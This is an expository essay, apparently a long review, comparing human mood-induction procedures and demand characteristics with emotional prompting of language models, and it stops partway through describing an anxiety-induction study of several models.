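# Human mood-induction methods and demand characteristics as a guide to emotional prompting of language models

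## Mood induction, demand characteristics and emotional prompts

A mood induction procedure is a standard laboratory method for briefly changing a participant's mood. Psychologists have used them since the 1960s, mainly to find out whether a sad, happy or anxious mood changes how people remember, judge and decide. In the Velten procedure, one of the earliest, participants read a graded series of statements about themselves and try to feel the mood the statements suggest. Other experimenters show film clips or ask participants to recall an emotional event. People who are already sad differ from cheerful people in many other ways, so a researcher studying the effects of sadness has to induce it in participants chosen at random.

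Researchers have recently applied much the same design to large language models. In emotional prompting, they place emotional text in a model's input to change its later answers. The answers often change, but it is less clear what the change means. Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question in people, which is whether participants felt the mood or gave the response that the experimenter seemed to want.

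### The four parts of the experiment

In a mood-induction experiment, some participants receive an induction, which is material or an event meant to shift their mood. Participants in the control condition receive something comparable with either no emotional content or the opposite emotional content. A manipulation check, usually a self-report scale, measures whether the induction produced the intended mood. Researchers then measure a behavioural outcome that the mood is supposed to affect, such as memory, risk-taking or the price a person will pay.

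*What Makes Us Feel Good or Bad* used a job interview to induce mood. Participants received either positive or negative feedback from a fictitious expert, and the researchers compared the two groups with each other. They collected ratings of mood and self-esteem as a manipulation check, and used the information sampling task to measure how much evidence participants gathered before committing to an answer. The feedback moved ratings of how good or bad participants felt by about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large effect, and it did so equally for positive and negative mood. It did not change decisions in the sampling task.

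That pattern has two possible explanations. Perhaps the participants' moods changed, but mood does not affect this task. Or the participants may have overstated their moods in the ratings, because someone who is asked about their feelings right after harsh feedback can see what answer would make sense. The manipulation check cannot show which explanation is right, because it relies on those same ratings.

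### Mood, emotion and the two dimensions

Psychologists usually define an emotion as a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as anger at an insult, and a mood as a longer-lasting state that tends to be milder and need not be about anything. The distinction is not sharp, and mood inductions often provoke an emotion in order to produce a mood. For example, an experimenter may give participants bad interview feedback, expecting them to be disappointed about the interview and hoping that the resulting low mood will carry over to an unrelated task.

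Researchers commonly rate moods and emotions by valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). *Comparison of Two Mood Induction Procedures* (2010) targeted one mood for each combination: sadness (unpleasant, low arousal), anger (unpleasant, high arousal), serenity (pleasant, low arousal) and happiness (pleasant, high arousal). It collected ratings of valence and arousal before and after the induction to see whether both changed.

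The grid separates valence from arousal, which are often confused. If angry participants take more risks than serene ones, the cause may be feeling bad or feeling stirred up, and researchers cannot tell which if they record only "negative mood". The job-interview feedback changed valence but not arousal, so its null result for decisions applies only to pleasantness. Anxiety, the state in the model example below, is unpleasant and high in arousal.

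An induced mood also has to last until the behavioural outcome is measured, and experimenters have often assumed that it does. *Trajectories of Mood Induction Procedure Effects* noted that little research had tested this assumption. The study assigned 401 undergraduates to one of three sad inductions or a neutral one, then measured their mood repeatedly to trace how the induced mood faded.

### Orne's "good subject"

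The doubt about the ratings concerns demand characteristics, a term introduced around 1960 by Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who studied hypnosis. He defined them as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". Later writers cite the account in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962). Experimental psychology had borrowed its method from physics, where the investigator exposes an object to a condition and records the reaction. Orne objected that a person in a laboratory tries to work out what is going on. The cues include campus rumour, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room, and the procedure itself. One of his examples applies directly to mood research: if a test is given twice with a treatment in between, any student will realise that the experimenter expects a change.

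Orne's interest in demand characteristics grew out of how readily his participants obeyed. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour asked why, while those he asked to do them as part of an experiment asked where. He then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave participants some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, with no watch and no finishing time. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. In a harsher version, a card told participants to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces and begin the next. They still went on for several hours, and explained afterwards that they took it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne acknowledged that these were informal pilots with three or four people per group. They show that participants will comply with even pointless requests, but not that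 they bend their answers towards a hypothesis.

Orne had other evidence for that second claim. Participants often asked at the end whether they had "ruined" the experiment, which he took as a sign that they wanted to be a "good subject" and see the study succeed. In one of his earlier studies, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. He also described an experiment he ran with his colleague Karl Scheibe on sensory deprivation, the practice of isolating people from sights and sounds, which at the time seemed to disturb their thinking. They left out the deprivation. Participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button within reach; a second group of ten were told they were controls and had no button. On 13 of 14 measures,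 the two groups differed in the direction that sensory deprivation would predict. Only six of the differences passed a lenient 10 per cent threshold, but the combined result was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001, one-tailed), so the experiment's trappings, such as the release forms and panic button, had produced part of the effect expected from deprivation.

Orne thought that participants play the good subject's role largely without knowing it, rather than simply lying. He also held that no experiment can be free of demand characteristics, so researchers have to measure their influence. Later researchers have used the term more loosely. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, found it applied to the mere awareness of being watched, to real changes in behaviour and to errors in reporting,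 and recommended that nobody use it without qualification. Here the term has Orne's original sense and refers only to the cues, not to how participants respond to them.

### What participants do with a guessed hypothesis

A participant who has guessed the hypothesis may comply with it, resist it or ignore it. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, add that participants may also guess wrong, in which case one who is trying to help can accidentally work against the researcher.

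Orne worried most about compliance. Nichols and Maner, in *The good-subject effect* (2008), told participants the supposed hypothesis and found that they tended to confirm it, though this depended on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. According to Corneille and Lush, none of the participants admitted to knowing the hypothesis when asked afterwards. A participant who complies may fake the expected feeling, or may deliberately imagine it until some of it is real. Corneille and Lush also describe phenomenological control, in which people generate the expected experience without noticing that they have done so. In one older experiment they cite, people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt; about 30 per cent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. This complicates mood research, because a participant can comply and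 still feel the mood.

Orne suspected that students resist the expected result when it is too obvious, trying so hard to be honest that they become biased the other way. Other participants resist because they dislike being steered.

Recent evidence has strengthened the case that participants ignore demand cues. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,252 people through the survey platform Prolific. In the first experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected people to give more than they normally would. In this group, 57 per cent thought the hypothesis was that people would send a large share, compared with 14 per cent of a control group. But they gave an average of 35 cents, compared with 32 in the control group,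 a difference that could be due to chance. Experiments using a moral dilemma and a rating of warmth towards one's own political camp gave the same result, and the pooled data made an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation very unlikely.

The warmth rating is the closest of the three to a mood scale, since participants lose nothing by moving a slider. But around 70 per cent of participants in that experiment expected the images they saw to leave the average person's feelings unchanged. A sad film is a more believable treatment, and compliance may depend largely on believing that the treatment works.

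Across the wider literature, demand effects are small on average but vary widely. Coles and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. Answers shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but a new study's effect could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.89 in favour of the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. Because the effect varies this much, researchers cannot correct for demand by subtracting a standard amount.

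Some psychologists doubt that participants act as "good subjects" who try to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, a paper in the dispute over why people can feel a fake hand as their own, cites a review concluding that participants mostly want to follow instructions well and care little about the hypothesis. The difference between these motives is subtle in people, but it matters more for a language model trained to follow instructions.

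### What a language model receives and returns

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. A program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Everything the model can draw on at a given step, including the prompt and its own earlier output, is its context. A setting called temperature controls the picking. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

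*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

At temperature *T* = 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. As *T* approaches 0, the program nearly always picks the most probable token and the answer hardly varies, so repeating a run is not equivalent to testing another participant.

Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model cooperative, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers deliberately give chatbots a strong tendency to do what people ask, whereas an undergraduate's wish to help varies with the day and the experimenter.

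*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) shows how emotional prompting works in practice. One prompt opens by asking the model to name something that makes it "very anxious". A first-person passage of about 100 words on public speaking follows, which includes "My palms start to sweat, my heart rate increases". The prompt then gives an item from an anxiety questionnaire written for people, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with four numbered options from "almost never" to "almost always". The model returns a single number. The researchers repeated this for each of the 21 items and averaged the answers into an anxiety score.

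The study has the same four parts as the human experiment. The passage is the induction, a neutral factual text or no text is the control, the questionnaire is the manipulation check, and ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped answer measure the behavioural outcome. In all six models the researchers retained, anxiety scores were higher after anxious text than after neutral text. However, compared with no text, neutral text raised the rate of biased answers to the stereotype questions about as much as anxious text did.

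The procedure differs from a human study in several ways. A human participant watches the film once, so its effect has to last until they respond. Coda-Forno and colleagues put the whole passage before every item, so the induction was still in the context for each answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the passages, and the researchers gave them to every model rather than using each model's own report. The models also have no skin conductance or heart rate to measure.

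In other studies the induction resembles the question even more closely. *MindShift* (2025) prompts models with self-descriptions that vary in strength, rather like Velten statements. The strong version for anxiety begins "I am very anxious, moody and insecure", so a model that is then given an anxiety questionnaire already has most of the answer in its context.

### What a higher score could mean

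A model's anxiety score could rise after an anxious text for several reasons. The text may have changed something inside the model that works like a mood and would also alter its answers on unrelated topics. On the role-play account, the model's emotional output portrays a character, here the anxious speaker in the passage, rather than a state of its own. The model could also be complying, with the passage and the questionnaire together acting as cues to the wanted answer. The simplest explanation is textual consistency, since a document in which someone dreads public speaking seldom continues with that person ticking "almost never" on an anxiety scale. These explanations overlap, and the score alone is consistent with all of them.

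The question is what such a rise shows, and which lessons from human research help to answer it. Psychologists have spent half a century on the narrower problem of distinguishing a mood that participants feel from one they report because the study seems to call for it. They have developed neutral controls, disguised purposes, delayed measures and interviews after the session. Several of these safeguards rely on facts about people. A cover story works only if participants don't see through it, and a delayed measure is informative because it tests whether the mood lasts after the film that induced it has ended. Before borrowing a safeguard for a language model, researchers have to check whether anything comparable holds for the model.

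## How Velten statements, film clips and recall tasks induce mood in people

Velten statements, film clips and recall tasks are among the most widely used mood inductions, and they differ in how much participants have to do. A film clip provides the story, faces and music. With Velten statements, participants get only words, which they have to treat as their own thoughts. In a recall task, participants also have to supply the content, so the experimenter has to tell them what mood the memory should fit. This makes it harder to hide what the study is about.

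### The Velten procedure

Emmett Velten introduced his procedure in *A laboratory task for induction of mood states* (1968). He wanted evidence for a type of cognitive therapy that makes patients aware of how their interpretations of events affect their feelings. If the theory behind the therapy was right, people who said gloomy things about themselves should start to feel gloomy.

Out, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2020) describe a Velten procedure in *Gradual positive and negative affect induction*. Each participant read 60 sentences aloud. The elated and depressed lists both opened with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day" and gradually became more extreme. The elated list ended with "God, I feel great!" The depressed list included "It often seems that no matter how hard I try, things still go wrong" and ended with a wish to go to sleep and never wake up. A third group read neutral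 sentences, mostly plain facts. Afterwards, participants picked the adjectives that applied to them from a long list and did several other tasks while the experimenter counted the words they spoke. The depressed group picked more depressive adjectives than the elated group and spoke less. The neutral group generally scored in between.

Participants have to try to feel what they read, as well as read it. Seibert and Ellis (1991), in *A convenient self-referencing mood induction procedure*, printed the full instructions for their shorter version. Participants agree to respond to each statement as though it "had been my own original thought". They picture a scene in which they once felt that way and say aloud whatever comes to mind. They turn to the next statement when a tone sounds every 20 seconds, which is the same pace as Velten's. The instructions also warn that they may feel like resisting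 at first, and promise that going along with the mood will teach them to control their moods.

Seibert and Ellis gave the neutral group none of this and told them only to read. The sad group therefore differed from the neutral group both in reading sad sentences and in having agreed to feel sad. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, separated the two. All their participants watched a film clip and then listened to music. During the music, some read Velten statements while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the target mood. The statements produced no more happiness or sadness than trying to enter the mood with closed eyes. The film and music may have left little for the statements to add, but the result raises the possibility that much of the Velten effect comes from the instruction to feel the mood.

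Experimenters have varied the delivery considerably. *Phenomenological Characteristics of Autobiographical Memories* projected the 60 depressed statements on a screen for about 10 seconds each, to groups of 20 to 34 people. Schare and Lisman (1984), in *Self-statement induction of mood*, gave 72 participants either 25 or 50 statements. Both versions shifted mood ratings, but the full 50 had the greatest effect. Out and colleagues kept Velten's gradual build-up but replaced the sentences with 40 photographs, which some participants described aloud and others only looked at. The increasingly unpleasant photographs lowered the mood of those who described them, but the pleasant ones did not raise it. Describing the photographs had no more effect than looking at them, which suggests that an induction does not get its strength from putting emotional material into words.

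The procedure's main advantage is that everyone in a condition gets the same words in the same order. *Childhood socioeconomic deprivation, but not current mood, is associated with behavioural disinhibition* notes that Velten matched his three sets of statements for linguistic properties. Another laboratory can repeat the induction exactly, or change its length by adding or removing statements.

The most obvious weakness of Velten's procedure is that people who read 60 increasingly miserable sentences and then fill in a mood questionnaire can easily guess what the researcher expects. The dispute over whether Velten's participants simply complied began with his own control groups. Some statements also hint at the results expected later, such as one that Seibert and Ellis point to, "I just can't make up my mind, it's so hard to make simple decisions". Velten measured how long people took to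 decide, so a slow participant may have been sad or may have been acting on that suggestion.

The wording of Velten statements can also cause problems. When Seibert and Ellis tried out draft statements on 144 students, some laughed during the sad induction or said "That's stupid", usually at phrases they would never use themselves. Seibert and Ellis rewrote those statements in current student language, but that language became dated too. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues later dropped "My future is so bright I've got to wear shades" after people who tested the list complained about it. The neutral statements are also a poor match for the emotional ones because they are about things like Utah's nickname, not the reader. A difference between the groups could therefore come from thinking about oneself rather than from mood.

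The experimenter also cannot see how a participant gets into the mood. Clark (1983), in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, argued that for this reason the procedure's success does not support the cognitive theory of depression, contrary to some commentators' claims. It would support the theory only if the statements themselves lowered mood, but a participant might barely take them in and think about a bereavement instead.

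### Film clips

Researchers who induce mood with film put most of their effort into choosing the clips. *How robust is the language architecture?*, a study of mood and language comprehension, used five clips from the animated comedy *Happy Feet* and five from the tragedy *Sophie's Choice*. Each clip had to be as cheerful or as depressing as possible, hold together as a unit and make sense within the larger plot. The clips averaged just under four minutes, so participants watched 18 or 19 minutes of film per session. Afterwards they rated the clips on adjectives such as "cheerful" and "sad", mixed with less emotional ones such as "complicated". Everyone rated *Happy Feet* as positive and *Sophie's Choice* as negative. But they were rating the films rather than their own moods, and a viewer can recognise that *Sophie's Choice* is sad without feeling sad.

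Researchers can avoid this work by using a validated set of clips, which earlier viewers have rated for the emotions they provoke. James Gross and Robert Levenson published a well-known set in 1995. According to *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019), the main sets in current use all date from after 1990. Standard clips let different laboratories show the same material, which they can't do when each participant supplies a memory.

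The instructions for watching a film clip can be as direct as Velten's or leave out any mention of mood. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues told participants to get into a happy or sad mood and then showed them four minutes of *The Lion King*. The happy group saw the song "Hakuna Matata" and the sad group saw the death of the young lion's father. But a film can move people without such an instruction, so an experimenter can present it as part of a study about something else. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues say that the risk of demand characteristics with film depends greatly on how specific the instructions are.

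Film is also closer to everyday emotional experience than a list of sentences, and it avoids the ethical problem of staging a real misfortune. But two clips differ in much more than mood. Popular films vary in camera angle, lighting, setting and characters, and a comedy may hold attention better than the documentary about magnets that Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues used as their neutral clip. They removed some of these differences by taking the happy and sad clips from the same film. Following a plot also takes concentration, so film is less suitable for people with cognitive impairments.

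A sad clip rarely produces only sadness. In *The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence*, the negative clip raised sadness by 1.44 standard deviations and lowered happiness by 1.46. The clips also affected every other emotion the researchers measured, some strongly. If participants then behave differently on a task, researchers cannot tell whether sadness, anger or something else was responsible.

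### Recall tasks

A recall task asks participants to relive, as vividly as they can, an event from their own lives in which they felt the target emotion. In the script from UBC Vision Lab's *Mood Induction Procedures*, the experimenter openly tells the participant that they are about to get into an anxious, happy, sad or calm mood, and gives an example from the experimenter's own memories. The experimenter puts on suitable music, dims the lights and leaves, returning every five minutes so that the participant can mark their mood on a grid of pleasantness and energy. The script also has the experimenter advise the participant to recall as much detail as possible, because more detail brings the feeling back more strongly. The experimenter says that the goal is to feel, for example, as sad as possible and that this matters a great deal for the research, then asks, "are you willing to try?" A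 participant eager to help the research, whom Orne called a "good subject", would know from these instructions which mood the experimenter wanted.

Other versions have participants describe the event to an interviewer or write it down. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 recall studies, including several with writing. Benau and Atchley had 31 people think of a sad memory in as much detail as possible while listening to a slowed-down piece by Prokofiev, and then write the memory down. Sadness rose by 1.25 standard deviations and happiness fell by almost as much. The music probably contributed, so these changes can't be attributed to writing alone.

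Cady and colleagues got a very different result when 124 young adults wrote about happy memories attached to songs from five periods of their lives. Their average positive affect was 2.74 out of 5 beforehand and 2.78 afterwards. The scale may partly explain this, since it includes feelings such as being "active", which a fond memory need not produce. Still, people can write at length about happy events without reporting a better mood.

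Recall has an advantage over film clips and Velten statements because it uses participants' own memories, which are about things that matter to them, and memories also provoke emotions in everyday life. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues cite a comparison by Jallais and Gilet in which recall worked better than music or guided imagery. They consider it especially good for inducing positive moods, though Cady's result is a reason for caution.

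A drawback of recall tasks is that the experimenter does not control the content. One participant may remember a failed exam and another a parent's death, and some people will have no suitable memory or will not want to revisit it. The task can also bring back a real trauma. A single memory usually evokes several emotions as well. When Allen and colleagues asked for negative memories, ratings shifted for sadness, anger, guilt, anxiety, fear, disgust and shame. When Burns and colleagues assigned people to recall an event that had made them angry, sad or joyful, general negative affect rose in both the angry and the sad groups.

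### How large the effects are

Psychologists usually report the strength of an induction as a standardised effect,

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average mood ratings of the induced and comparison groups and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' ratings vary. Dividing by *s* lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires.

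*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020), the largest review, combined 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average induced participant reports more of the target mood than about 91 per cent of the comparison group. This does not mean that participants were extremely sad or happy, since on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, such an effect would move an average of 4 to about 5.3.

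Joseph and colleagues also found that inducing a positive emotion lowers negative ones, and vice versa. Inducing sadness therefore makes people less happy as well as sadder.

Researchers still often use a 1996 review by Westermann and colleagues to compare the strength of the procedures. It pooled 250 effects from 11 procedures and found that a film or story worked best for both positive and negative moods, and that negative moods were generally easier to induce. Giving participants a small gift is also highly effective for inducing elation, and researchers can use imagined scenes, Velten statements or staged failure on a task to induce depressed moods. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues point out that the review covered studies published between 1975 and 1990, before most of the sets of film clips used today existed. The review also compares procedures across experiments with different participants,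 instructions and questionnaires, so its ranking is weaker evidence than a trial that compares the procedures directly.

Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues combined 45 studies of film clips alone, with 6,675 participants. They included only studies that used positive, negative and neutral clips in similar designs. Compared with neutral clips, negative clips changed ratings of pleasantness by 1.69 standard deviations and positive clips by 1.22. (The paper's abstract gives 1.49 for negative clips, but in the results section 1.49 is the average across all the effects.) Arousal changed by 1.77 standard deviations for negative clips and 1.34 for positive clips.

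The studies behind these averages found widely different effects. More than 90 per cent of the variation between studies reflected real differences in effect rather than chance, and the number of clips, the type of participant and the other features the researchers coded explained little of it. The researchers also found signs of publication bias for positive clips. Studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, so 1.22 is probably somewhat too high.

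The gap between negative and positive inductions may exist because many volunteers start in a reasonably good mood, which leaves less room for improvement. Neutral clips are also often relaxing nature films, so cheerful clips are compared with something already pleasant. Joseph and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a general human tendency to react more strongly to negative things, though both explanations could be true.

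Nearly all these figures come from participants' reports of their own mood just after the induction. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues excluded studies without self-report, and they cite earlier work showing that self-report gives larger effects than physiological, cognitive or behavioural measures. Part of that difference may arise because measures such as heart rate are crude indicators of sadness. But the figure of 1.32 still measures a change in reported mood, and demand characteristics may account for part of it.

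### People who do not respond

Average changes in mood also don't show how many people fail to respond. Clark estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of participants don't respond to Velten's depressed statements, while almost everyone responds to sad music. He still thought the statements produced a good likeness of mild depression in those who did respond, partly because they changed some measures that are hard to fake.

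If researchers keep non-responders in the analysis, the sad group includes many people who are not sad, and any effect of sadness on behaviour looks smaller than it is. For example, if 40 per cent do not respond, an average shift of one standard deviation means that the rest shifted by about 1.7. But excluding non-responders undoes the random assignment, because those left in the sad group can talk themselves into a mood on request and may well be more imaginative or more obliging than the neutral group. Clark raised the related concern that results from such a selected group may not apply to people in general.

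### How long the mood lasts

An induced mood often fades before the participant finishes the experimental task. *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media* compared films with a slide show of emotional photographs and tracked how the moods faded. The moods weakened quickly in the first two minutes and then returned slowly towards their starting level. Films had a longer-lasting effect than slides. Arousal faded sooner than pleasantness or unpleasantness, so a participant who was anxious at first may just feel a bit low a few minutes later. The physiological measurements did not fully confirm the pattern. The researchers recommend using short tasks or maintaining the mood with music.

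Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi (2024), in *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction task*, used a much more intensive induction. Students read all 60 Velten statements in Japanese, linked each to a personal memory and listened to matching music throughout. Immediately afterwards, the negative group's sadness had risen by 12 points on a 100-point scale. All the students then solved 18 planning puzzles and rated their mood again. By then, the negative group's sadness was within a point of its original level, but their happiness was still about 8 points down. In the positive group, cheerfulness rose after the induction and returned to its original level after the puzzles.

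The puzzles themselves may have ended the mood by absorbing the students' attention. Either way, a rating taken before a task does not show that the mood was present during it. Many experiments collect only that rating, because asking again halfway through would interrupt the task and remind participants what the study is about.

### Inductions over the internet

Online, the experimenter can't control the lighting or see whether someone laughs at the sad statements, and results have been mixed. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of internet studies that found no evidence that happiness inductions were effective. They therefore combined several procedures, showing four minutes of film and then playing four minutes of music, which participants heard while reading Velten statements or with their eyes closed. The analysis included 445 people who had passed a screening for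 depressed mood. Compared with the neutral groups, the positive induction raised joviality by 1.35 standard deviations and the negative induction raised sadness by 1.28.

These effects are not quite comparable with the figures above, though they look similar in size to laboratory effects. The researchers divided by the standard deviation of people's *changes* in mood, which is smaller than that of their moods and so makes the effects look larger. On the 0-to-4 scale, joviality rose by 0.62 points in the positive groups and fell by 0.25 in the neutral groups, so over a quarter of the difference came from the neutral groups becoming less cheerful while they learned about magnets. Measured against the ordinary spread of joviality ratings, the positive groups improved by 0.68 standard deviations from their starting point. The same calculation for sadness gives 0.98.

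The instructions may also have contributed to the reported mood changes. To reduce demand characteristics, Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues told everyone not to worry if they didn't feel the mood at once, and to answer honestly. In the same message, they told participants that the procedure "has worked well on a lot of people" and asked them to try their best. A helpful participant could take that as encouragement to report a change. The researchers checked whether people who like to present themselves favourably reacted more strongly to the positive and negative inductions, and found no clear sign of it. However, participants could want to help the experimenter without being especially concerned with looking good.

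Monno and colleagues also worked online, and their neutral condition made people less happy. They accompanied the neutral sentences with "Neptune" from Holst's *The Planets*, which an earlier version of the procedure had used as neutral music. Happiness in that group fell by 23 points out of 100, compared with 17 in the group that read the depressed statements. Replacing the Velten facts with neutral sentences about the reader reduced the fall to 15 points, and replacing the music with recordings of crickets or a street reduced it to 8. They could detect the problem because they had measured everyone's mood before the induction. If they had measured it only afterwards, they could easily have concluded that the depressed statements had no effect.

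## How emotional prompts are given to language models

In an online mood induction, the experimenter controls little besides what participants see and hear through their devices. A language model receives even less, only a prompt that is usually text and sometimes includes an image. Researchers have still adapted most human procedures to this format. They tell a model what mood it is in, give it a distressing story, or ask it to write about something that makes it anxious. These correspond roughly to Velten statements, film clips and recall tasks. Psychologists also lower people's moods by telling them they have done badly, and the equivalent for a model would be a discouraging remark about its answers.

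### Mood statements

The simplest emotional prompt assigns the model a mood. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "You are happy today." Like a Velten statement, this gives the recipient a mood to adopt. But a model typically gets one sentence before the task, whereas Velten's participants worked through 60 statements and had time to try to feel each one.

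The strength of the mood a prompt suggests is also hard to control. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that giving a model numerical values for an emotion often works less well than naming the emotion, which is one reason they adjust emotion vectors inside the model instead. Researchers who rely on prompts have to vary the strength by using stronger or weaker words.

First-person statements look even more like Velten's, but the "I" can be the user rather than the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences such as "I am extremely sad" before medical exam questions, with weaker versions that said "very sad" or just "sad". They meant the sentence to express the user's mood, and a chatbot would ordinarily interpret it that way. This is like an experimenter telling a participant that she is sad before handing over a test. Her statement might affect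 the participant, but in Velten's procedure participants agree to treat each statement as their own thought. A closer match would need a prompt that makes clear that the statement describes the model.

### Stories and images

An emotional narrative is the nearest textual equivalent of a film clip, since the experimenter provides the events and the model only has to read them. In the best-known example, researchers gave GPT-4 accounts of traumatic events before an anxiety questionnaire. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) report that Wekenborg and colleagues wrote scenarios to evoke states such as sadness and anxiety, then asked several models to rate the intensity of each state. Models that accept images can also be given pictures of, for example, frightening or disgusting scenes.

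In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, Onysk and Huys (2025) used a procedure that is closer to emotional prompting than showing people a film. They had 553 people listen to positive or negative narratives, reproduce what they had heard, and then write a continuation that matched the original as closely as possible. One group first thought about similar situations in their own lives, which added recall to the procedure. The narratives affected both participants' mood and what they wrote. Because language models work by continuing the text they are given, a matching continuation from a model is much weaker evidence of a mood than one from a person.

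Onysk and Huys's other study shows that a model can produce a convincing questionnaire score from someone else's story. They asked 704 people to write at least 30 words in answer to each of eight questions about symptoms of depression, and then to complete standard questionnaires. Language models then chose responses to the multiple-choice questions based on each person's written answers. The best model's total depression scores correlated at 0.87 with people's own scores. The model could also estimate anxiety from the answers about depression, with a correlation of 0.75.

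When the model received a depressed person's answers, it predicted from the text how that person would respond, which is no reason to think the model itself became depressed. An emotional-prompting study also puts a personal narrative before a questionnaire item, so the same kind of prediction could produce the rise in the score.

### Texts about the model's own feelings

Asking a model to describe something that makes it anxious is closer to an imagination task, in which participants picture themselves in an invented situation, than to a recall task. The request resembles a recall task in that the experimenter names the target emotion and the respondent supplies the content, but a person in a recall task has a past to draw on. One of the passages that Coda-Forno and colleagues used describes a terror of public speaking "Even though I have done a few presentations in the past", and another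 mentions "sleepless nights". The model that wrote them had neither given presentations nor lost sleep, so it was composing a plausible account of an anxious person's experience.

Four of the six models in that study received passages written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rather than their own, so for them the procedure was more like reading a story than doing a recall task.

Some systems have a store of past events to search. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, built a bank of 8,030 short texts, each with an emotion label, and asked a system to find the episode that a question referred to. When the system searched by emotional similarity alone, it recovered the right emotion for 29 per cent of questions but the right episode for only 4 per cent. Searching by factual content found the right episode for 72 per cent. A system can thus name the correct feeling while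 drawing on the wrong event. Even when it retrieves the right event, it reads it from a database like any other text.

### Discouraging remarks and failure

A user could mimic the harsh feedback in the job-interview study by letting a model answer some questions and then telling it that its work was poor and that they had expected better. Existing emotional prompts more often contain encouragement ("believe in your abilities") or a request to "take another look".

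Unlike a sad story, a discouraging remark also carries information about the model's answers. A model that is told its answers are wrong has reason to change them, whether or not the remark induces anything like a low mood. If the model then answers more cautiously, the researcher cannot tell whether the information or the mood caused the change. Failure feedback given to people has the same weakness, so experimenters usually measure its effects on an unrelated task.

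Telling a model about failure also differs from having it fail. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states induced by description, where the input names or describes the state, from states induced by consequences, where the state results from the outcomes of the machine's own actions. In the second case, for example, an agent's tools might repeatedly fail without any text calling the situation hopeless. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states. Among the studies that described a language model's state in psychiatric terms, they found none that had induced the state without text describing it.

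An experiment on people by Olsson and Phelps illustrates why the route to an emotion matters. Some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person being shocked, and some were told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups then showed the same fear response, measured by skin conductance, when they saw the face. When the face appeared too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, those who had only been told no longer responded. Nearly all emotional prompts resemble the version in which people were told about the shock.

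### The anxiety study by Coda-Forno and colleagues

Coda-Forno and colleagues first checked whether the models answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently. They submitted each item with its four answer options in all 24 possible orders. They also reworded every item, in case the published questionnaire was in a model's training text. They kept a model only if its average score varied little when the order changed (a variance below 0.4) and its answers to the original and reworded items correlated above 0.5.

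Only six of the twelve models passed: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, Google's PaLM 2 and the open-source Falcon-40b-instruct. GPT-4 passed easily, with a variance of 0.035 and a correlation of 0.78. GPT-3 and Falcon barely passed, with variances of 0.36 and 0.39 and correlations of 0.53 and 0.51. The order of the options hardly affected Claude-2, but its answers to the original and reworded items correlated at only 0.11, so its score depended on the phrasing. Psychologists rarely need to screen human participants this way, because people who often worry will usually say so wherever "often" appears in the list.

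Without any added text, three of the six models scored about the same as a human sample, GPT-3 and Falcon scored higher, and PaLM 2 scored lower. The researchers then placed one of ten anxious texts or one of ten neutral texts before each item. The neutral texts were responses to a request for a fact and covered subjects such as mammoths, Antarctica and the invention of the chocolate chip cookie.

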